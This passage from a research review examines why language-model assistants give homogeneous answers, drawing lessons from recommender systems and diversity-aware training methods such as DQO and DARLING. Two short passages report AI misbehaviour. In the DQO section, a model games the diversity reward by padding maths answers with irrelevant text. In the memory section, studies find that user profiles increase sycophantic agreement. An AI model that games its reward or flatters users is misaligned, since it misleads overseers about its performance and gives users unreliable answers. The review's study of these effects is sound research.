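| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family often gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but they weren't very good, so its utility was low. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though all eight worked or studied at the same university. Comparing eight people with one model answering repeatedly is fair for an assistant that answers millions of people, but one person asked for a riddle ten times might also repeat themselves.

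These models had all been tuned, so the test doesn't show which stage of training narrowed them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research suggesting that preference tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, preserved diversity, while a method that trains directly on comparisons reduced it. After tuning, the sampled answers to a question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Agreement isn't necessarily a fault on factual questions, where a model that varied its answers might be wrong more often. Narrowing also isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give more varied answers than the data they are meant to match.

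Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models also give similar answers. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts from real users and sampled 50 answers to each. They measured similarity by comparing a language model's representations of the answers' meanings, with a score of 1 meaning identical. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and between different models it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

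In the paper's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores need a better baseline. The original study compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.1. But two answers to the same question in a similar style typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, as with a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Pairs of answers from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

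The metaphors also clustered differently in 750 new answers from 15 models: 80.5% used a river, and the rest were spread over many less common images instead of forming a second cluster. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models' preference for this metaphor may partly reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowdworkers to check this, but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

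Prompts can recover some variety without retraining. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked the model to list several answers with a probability for each. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers whose main idea could be identified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

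### ChatGPT as a recommender

An assistant can give nearly the same answer to a given prompt every time and still recommend many different things overall, because users write different prompts. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (*Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lists of books, musical artists or films that people had liked, and asked for 50 recommendations per list. They scored the top ten against items the same person had liked that were not on the list, and compared the models with conventional recommenders.

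The table compares GPT-4 with the most accurate collaborative filter and a list of the most popular items. Popularity is the average number of users in the training data who had interacted with a recommended item.

| | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the catalogue | 2,234 | 1,507 | 1,862 |
| Items recommended to anyone: GPT-4 | 1,004 | 944 | 553 |
| Items recommended to anyone: collaborative filter | 1,888 | 831 | 744 |
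| Items recommended to anyone: most popular | 17 | 27 | 40 |
| Popularity: GPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| Popularity: collaborative filter | 44 | 153 | 100 |
| Popularity: most popular | 138 | 348 | 182 |

GPT-4 favoured popular items, but slightly less than the collaborative filter did for books and films, and much less for music. It covered more of the music catalogue than the filter did, but less of the book and film catalogues. GPT-4 was the most accurate system for books, while the filter was somewhat more accurate than GPT-4 for music and much more accurate for films. For people with at most ten recorded items, GPT-4 was more accurate than the filter in all three areas, probably because it could draw on general knowledge when there was little behaviour to learn from.

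Di Palma and colleagues also report high novelty, particularly for books, but their novelty measures count only recommendations that match a person's hidden items. Random recommendations therefore score close to zero, even though most are obscure. GPT-4's high score for books may largely reflect its accuracy.

The diversity figures measure aggregate diversity, not how varied each person's list was or how much the answers would change if the same person asked again. The models may also have seen the data before, as the paper cites research finding that GPT-4 had memorized about 81% of a related MovieLens dataset.

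### Adding a determinant to the reward

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues change the training objective so that it scores a group of answers together. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), borrows the determinantal point process that Hulu and YouTube used to choose slates. For each prompt, the model writes *k* answers, usually four, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha \log \det L(y_1, \dots, y_k)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

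The table *L* holds the similarities between the answers' meanings, and α is the weight on diversity. Hulu's formula for choosing films has the same two terms, total relevance and the logarithm of a determinant. But Hulu used its formula to pick from existing films, while DQO uses its own to change which new answers a model is likely to write.

If two of the answers mean exactly the same thing, the determinant is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, which would make training unstable, so the researchers add 1 to each diagonal entry of *L*. They credit each answer with the amount it adds to the logarithm of the new determinant. With two answers and α = 1, an answer unrelated to the other gets 0.69 and an exact repeat gets 0.41.

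They also tried rewarding the average distance between pairs of answers, but this can score a set with repeats above a set without them. Suppose four answers recommend two very different cities, twice each. The two pairs of repeats are at distance 0 and the other four pairs are at distance 1, so the average is 0.67. Four different cities, each at distance 0.6 from the others, average only 0.6. The adjusted determinant is higher for the four different cities (13.1 compared with 9), because repeats add little volume.

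A test on travel recommendations produced this pattern. The researchers trained a model to recommend a city in three ways, and sampled 100 answers from each version:

| Training | Cities recommended (times) |
|---|---|
| Reward only | Tokyo (97), New York (3) |
| Reward and average distance | New Orleans (48), Asheville (37), Budapest (8), Barcelona (7) |
| Reward and determinant | Budapest (45), Chiang Mai (22), New Orleans (19), Hanoi (7), seven others (1 each) |

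The determinant spread the answers widest, but three cities still received 86 of the 100 recommendations. The three versions recommended the equivalent of 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6 equally common cities, as measured by the exponential of Shannon entropy.

On broader tasks, DQO increased variety with little or no loss of quality:

| Measure | Reward only | DQO |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions: score of one answer | 5.65 | 5.92 |
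| Following instructions: best score of ten answers | 8.39 | 8.74 |
| School maths: one answer correct | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| School maths: at least one of ten correct | 87.9% | 91.2% |

The gains for ten answers are expected from more varied attempts. The gain for a single answer is less certain, because the paper elsewhere reports a score of 6.56 for what appears to be the same DQO model, a discrepancy larger than the reported gain. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. With a higher weight on diversity (α = 2), the score for one answer fell to 5.42.

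A model can also game the diversity term. When the researchers rewarded maths answers only for being correct, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which made its answers look different. They switched to scoring the maths answers with a reward model, but needing one makes the method harder to use where an automatic check is the natural reward.

### Rewarding answers that are both good and different

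*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning. DARLING measures diversity with a classifier that groups a prompt's answers by meaning, rather than with a determinant. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

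Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The reward is quality multiplied by diversity, so a bug joke with a quality of 0.9 gets 0.6. A joke that differs from all the others has a diversity of 1, so with a quality of 0.7 it gets 0.7 and ranks above the bug joke. With a quality of 0.1, it would get only 0.1. Google's bonus for new interests also multiplied the reward.

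The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. They counted different answers with NoveltyBench, and GPT-4o judged quality by comparing each model's answers with those of a reference model:

| Model and training | Different answers out of 10 | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
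| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70 billion parameters, before this training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Reward only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The fall from 5.28 to 2.08 is more direct evidence of narrowing than a comparison of finished models, because it was measured on one model over the course of training on a reward. DARLING avoided the fall and also scored higher on quality. Li and colleagues suggest that varied attempts help the model explore during training and find better answers. On a set of hard prompts, however, the smaller model won 31.1% of comparisons after DARLING and 33.9% after training on the reward alone, a difference within the margins of error.

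Part of DARLING's gain in variety depended on a second change, which was to stop dividing differences in reward by their spread. This division is standard, but it can magnify noise when the answers are about equally good. With the division kept in, the smaller model gave 3.35 different answers instead of 5.49. Removing it without adding the diversity reward raised the count only from 2.08 to 2.28.

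In one example, a user shopping for a leather wallet asked for a single shop, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but each answer included a long explanation the user had asked it to leave out.

### More varied attempts at mathematics

DARLING also helped models solve competition problems. Compared with training for correctness alone, it raised the chance of a correct first attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. Variety helps here because an automatic checker can find the one correct attempt, just as a mixed slate of films helps someone who will watch only one. But the attempts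 have to differ in meaning. When the researchers rewarded unusual wording instead, the model often switched languages or commented on how hard the problem was.

Other methods for reasoning tasks borrow from exploration as well as diversity. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for novel answers, using essentially the same formula as LinUCB's uncertainty term. After ordinary training, a model did better than the original model when given a few attempts but worse when given many. The bonus removed this loss. On one set of competition problems, 80 attempts with the bonus did as well as 256 without it.

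Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, also use the determinant but count only correct solutions. They divide a fixed total reward among them according to how much each adds to the group, so diversity can't increase the total. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 46.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.4% for DQO.

### Who judged the answers

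Maths solutions can be checked, but the other results depend heavily on models' judgements of the answers. A reward model scored the quality of DQO's answers, and GPT-4o-mini was one of the judges of their diversity. People compared the answers for only 18 prompts, though they mostly agreed with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged DARLING's writing. DARLING's training also used a classifier that had learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the method was partly trained to do well on that benchmark.

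Model judges may also be least reliable where variety matters most. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended prompts. Reward models and other model judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about which of two answers was better, even if the answers were of similar overall quality.

None of these studies followed users over time. Sampling ten answers shows the range of answers a model can produce, but someone who asks once usually sees only one. The tests of DQO and DARLING can't show whether people who used the more varied models got better advice, tried more things or came back more often. A benchmark also wouldn't detect a benefit that takes weeks to appear, as the benefit at Pinterest did.

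## How recommending existing items differs from generating one answer

A varied slate helps mainly through its later positions, and an assistant that gives one answer has no later positions. In the earlier film example from the model of Peng and colleagues, with a 70% chance that the user wants romance and exponential values, short slates have these expected values:

| Films shown | Romance only | One action film, the rest romance |
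|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.35 |

The action film earns a place only in the third slot.

That order makes sense only if the second romance might be much better than the first. If any film of the right genre would satisfy the user, a second romance adds nothing, while an action film raises the chance of satisfying them from 70% to 100%. Variety therefore starts to help at the second or third option, depending on how choosy the user is.

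### Giving an assistant more than one slot

An assistant that names a single film should always name a romance to this user. If it chose genres in proportion to the user's tastes, it would be right less often (58% of the time instead of 70% in Steck's example). Training a model to vary its answers can also make it right less often when one answer suits more people than the alternatives. If two answers suit people equally well, choosing between them at random is no worse for the user.

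An assistant can also create slots by listing several options in one answer. Schaeffer and colleagues studied 750 answers from 15 models to a request for a metaphor about time. Of these, 132 offered several metaphors, and most of those came from five models. Counting every metaphor, the full set of answers had as much variety as 6.2 equally common comparisons would. The 617 answers that gave only one metaphor had the variety of just 1.9, so much of the variety came from the lists.

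Whether a list is worthwhile depends on how long the options take to read. In the film example, a second option adds at most 0.35 and a third at most 0.30. Those gains easily justify the few seconds it takes to read three film titles, but they may not justify reading three versions of a ten-page report.

Shorter drafts are a more promising case. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest had no AI. Readers rated the one-idea group's stories 5.4% more novel and 3.7% more useful (roughly, more publishable) than stories written without AI. For the five-idea group, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. These results are consistent with users picking the best of several options, but the experiment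 varied the number of ideas, not how different they were.

A clarifying question can do better than a single answer or a list. Asking "romance or action?" before naming one film raises the expected value from 0.70 to 1.00, and asking before naming three raises it from 1.35 to 1.83. But a list of one romance and one action film also scores 1.00, without making the user reply, so listing works better when answers are short and asking works better when they are long. If the assistant is already 95% sure of the genre, the question adds only 0.05 to a single recommendation and is probably a nuisance. Meta found that users rarely reward clarifying questions, so training on thumbs-up ratings may discourage even the useful ones.

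### Requests that leave less to guess

An answer to a factual question can be wrong in a way that a recommended film cannot. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types according to what should vary between answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer. A maths problem also has one answer, but there may be several ways to solve it. Creative writing can vary in plot and setting, and advice can vary in point of view.

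One study sampled five answers to each prompt. When the researchers raised the randomness or simply asked for different answers, models gave about two different answers on average to questions with only one correct answer, so some of the added variety was error. When the instructions specified what should vary, three commercial models gave one answer to such questions, and models found two or three methods for maths problems. This approach requires the model to recognize the type of request first, which the commercial models did correctly about 85% of the time and the open models about half the time.

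An assistant's user also says what they want, whereas a recommender usually has to infer it. If a user asks for "something romantic" and this raises the probability that they want a romance to 0.95, then with exponential values an action film would first appear in about the nineteenth slot. A user who dislikes the answer can also say so and get another within seconds.

People can ask only for things they can describe. A film fan may enjoy a documentary they could not have known to ask for. Someone who asks how to save a failing business may not know that closing it is an option, and if they get a fluent plan for saving it, they have no reason to ask again. The case for variety is therefore stronger when people ask for open-ended advice than when they give precise instructions, though both arrive as prompts.

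### Exploration without a catalogue

Much of the benefit of exploration at Google and Pinterest came from finding good new items, and creators on Google's platform also uploaded more. An assistant has no stock of unseen answers to test and no creators who will give up if nobody sees their work, so it would gain less from exploration.

The analogy is closer when an assistant recommends things that already exist, such as restaurants or cars. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. Like the greedy news site, these people could give up on the better option after a few unlucky results. When Hedden and Raghavan split people into groups that did not share results, the groups' combined records identified the better option more often. They also prove that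 this holds for any pair of options if enough people choose.

This is a weakness of having everyone rely on one assistant, but it is measured by what an observer with all the records would learn. People in an unlucky group would keep choosing the worse restaurant. Hedden and Raghavan add that a few people who have unusual tastes or ignore the recommendations can supply much of the missing information.

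They also doubt that users would welcome deliberate exploration, since nobody wants to buy a car that is probably second best to benefit later buyers. Large platforms explore anyway, but the stakes are usually lower. A dull video wastes a minute and the viewer knows it was dull, whereas a poor answer about a medicine may do lasting harm without the reader noticing. The reader may even approve of the answer, like the shoppers who rated a misleading assistant highly until they learned what they had bought. Exploring with a bad answer can therefore harm the reader and produce misleading feedback.

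Developers could limit exploration to answers they have good reason to think are sound, much as Spotify explored only among pre-selected items. For instance, they might vary the order of an explanation or the choice of example.

Developers would still have little feedback to learn from. Estimating a 5% click rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 1,900 views. Estimating the 0.1% rate at which Meta's users gave hearts with the same relative precision takes about 100,000 answers. Every reader of a news article sees the same text, but an assistant rarely writes exactly the same answer twice, so developers have to pool feedback on similar answers. Users' replies can partly make up for the scarce feedback, because "I tried that and it didn't work" is more informative than a missing click.

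Random sampling makes a model's answers vary, but unlike with a bandit's exploration, the developer learns nothing from that variation unless someone records what came of the answers. Exploration methods have carried over more easily to training on maths problems, where an automatic check supplies the outcome.

### Four kinds of variety

An assistant's answers can be varied in four different ways, and a different recommender finding bears on each:

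| Where the variety lies | Example | Relevant finding from recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Within one answer | One reply suggests three different cities | A mixed slate helps someone who will use only one item |
| Across repeated samples | The same prompt produces a different city each time | Drawing genres in proportion to tastes is right less often than always choosing the likeliest |
| Across a user's history | One person gets different kinds of trip over the years | Personalized podcasts narrowed what each Spotify listener played |
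| Across all users | Different people end up in different cities | Recommendations can broaden each person's choices while concentrating sales |

Variety within an answer, variety across repeated answers and variety in what different people choose can change independently. Suppose an assistant suggests Tokyo, Lisbon and Cairo to everyone who asks where to travel. Each answer is varied, but the same prompt always produces the same list, and most people may choose Tokyo. Another assistant might always suggest Lisbon to one user and Cairo to another. Each user sees little variety, but the two go to different places.

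Benchmarks such as NoveltyBench measure how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. The score matters little to someone who asks once, but it helps show how much answers vary across users, because each person who sends the same prompt receives a separate sample.

### Assistants that remember the user

Memory can reduce the variety one person sees. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, extracted 1,000 preferences from real conversations with chatbots and wrote a question to go with each. The question concerned the same subject in a different situation, so that the preference was relevant but did not settle the answer. Six models then answered every question ten times, with and without memory. These are the average numbers of meaningfully different answers from GPT-6 Sol:

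| What the model received | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The question only | 3.67 |
| The full history of conversations | 3.54 |
| Notes from MemoryOS, a memory system | 2.81 |
| Notes from mem0, another memory system | 2.16 |

Across the six models and five memory systems, memory reduced the entropy of the answers by 34%. The share of questions that got the same answer all ten times rose from about 6% to 34%. Providing the full history had little effect on average, so Tan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the way memory systems process conversations. The full history may also have had little effect because a model easily overlooks one preference in a long history of unrelated talk.

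The researchers selected questions that drew varied answers when memory was off, so answers to ordinary requests may narrow less. The test also repeats one question and doesn't follow anyone over time. Still, the effect is in the same direction as in Spotify's podcast experiment. Memory might also make answers differ more between users, as personalization did with podcasts, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

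A recommender that relies too heavily on someone's history shows them more of the same, such as another Hesse novel, while an assistant that does so may agree with them too readily. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Adding a memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the effect varied between models. *OP-Bench* (2026) suggests one cause. Memory systems retrieved many notes even for unrelated questions, and the models gave those notes more attention than the question.

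Tolety, Mika and colleagues compare sycophancy in personalized language models with recommenders that maximize engagement in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*. They argue that when a question has a verifiable answer, only the style of the response should depend on the user. On matters of opinion, helpful adaptation is much harder to tell from flattery because there is no correct answer to check against.

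Treating everyone alike also has drawbacks. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a system that gave mainly Western references when someone asked what a wedding looks like. A personalized assistant could serve people whom the default overlooks. The paper lists better representation of different values among the benefits of personalization, and reinforced biases and polarization among the risks. Adapting to a person's values could produce both, since the assistant may also stop challenging those values.

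The best experiment on personalization suggests that it may not explain every change in regular users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three assistants for five daily conversations about relationships. One assistant knew nothing about the user, one remembered earlier sessions and one had a summary of a long survey. Repeated use did more than personalization to change how competent, useful and close people found the assistant, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Similarly, MovieLens users' tastes narrowed whether or not they followed recommendations. But five days is too short to show what years of accumulated memory would do.

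### One model answering everyone

The simplest argument for consistently giving the best answer is that two people with the same tax question should get the same answer, and varying it for the sake of diversity would give one of them a worse one. Hedden and Raghavan make a broader case, mainly about hiring. They argue that if every firm ranks applicants with the same algorithm, no more people end up jobless, because the number of jobs stays the same. In their simulations, one system that pooled the information of many separate systems also chose better candidates than the separate systems did.

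They expect competition to limit uniformity as well. If all applicants send the same cover letter, anyone who writes a different one stands out. But hiring forces some variety because two firms cannot hire the same person full-time, while a million people can use the same metaphor.

In Doshi and Hauser's writing experiment, AI ideas improved readers' ratings of stories but made the stories more alike. In the group offered one idea, similarity rose by 10.7% of the range among stories written without AI. In the group offered five, it rose by 8.9%. More ideas from the same model helped each writer more but barely reduced the similarity. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

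*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) found that the loss of diversity depends on what the AI contributes. People wrote metaphors alone, with AI ideas, or with AI help in explaining metaphors they had thought of themselves. The pool of metaphors became significantly more uniform when the AI supplied ideas but not when it helped with explanations, although the explanations themselves became more similar in style. Readers rated individual work higher when the AI supplied the ideas, so writers have a reason to use AI ideas even though this makes the pool more uniform.

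The researchers also tried to replace the writers with language models that played people of the same ages, backgrounds and native languages. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, even the one people wrote with AI ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, with 75% of the variety of people writing alone. Raising GPT-4o mini's randomness to the highest setting made its writing more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

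*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, by Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), models how a shared assistant could make people's style more alike. A writer with preferred style *r* who uses an assistant with style *q* ends up at

$$(1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda q$$

where λ is the pressure to conform. Suppose one writer likes to open 60% of paragraphs with a question, another 20%, and the assistant does so in 30%. If λ is 0.5, the writers end up at 45% and 25%, and the gap between them has halved. If the developer keeps retraining the assistant on their writing, its own rate moves to 40%, but the gap between the writers stays at 20 points. Personalized assistants that learn from their own users can preserve more of the difference.

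In a second part of the model, writers choose how far to conform. They may conform too much because they enjoy benefits such as clearer prose but ignore the value of their distinctive style to others. The resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. Hedden and Raghavan, by contrast, cite a result on hiring in which free choice always achieves at least half of the best possible outcome. The incentives differ because a firm that looks beyond the shared ranking gets to hire the candidate whom others missed, while a writer who keeps an unusual style may give up the benefits of conforming and leave much of the gain to readers.

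It is harder to say how much uniformity already exists. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. Two people who each get 90% of a true-or-false test right will agree on 82% of the questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. For open-ended questions, Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may add less variety than developers expect. So someone who consults three assistants may not get three independent opinions.

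The right balance depends on the request. When one answer is clearly better, as with the tax question, everyone should get it. Choosing at random makes sense when many answers are about equally good, as with names for a café, because it doesn't hurt the individual and makes it less likely that several cafés in a town will share a name. Between these extremes, individual and collective interests conflict. Choosing each user's single recommendation at random to match the split in film tastes would disappoint another 12 users in every 100. A developer would see that loss in the ratings but not any collective gain, so training on individual ratings will tend to favour uniformity.

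### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from recommenders | Does it carry over to assistants? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval can rise while later value falls | Yes | The GPT-4o episode and the shopping experiment show the same problem |
| Test changes on randomly assigned users and follow them long enough | Yes | Users often learn whether advice was good only after acting on it |
| Choices across users can become more alike even as individuals benefit | Yes | AI ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar |
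| Judge a set by the item the user will use | With changes | It applies to lists and drafts, but a single answer has only one slot |
| Match the mix to the user's interests | With changes | It can guide a list, but drawing single answers in those proportions makes them right less often |
| Choose a measure of variety that matches what users value | With changes | What should vary depends on the task, and some questions have one correct answer |
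| Personalization can narrow what one person sees | With changes | Memory narrows answers in tests and can also increase flattery, but nobody has followed the narrowing over years |
| Explore to learn what users value | With changes | Errors can do harm and feedback is sparse, so exploration should stay among sound answers, and a question may be cheaper |
| Reserve space for new items to find hits and support creators | No, unless the assistant recommends existing things | Generated answers have no catalogue of unseen items and no creators to sustain |
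| Randomized choices help a system learn | No, if developers only sample answers at random | Sampling teaches nothing unless someone records the outcome and uses it |
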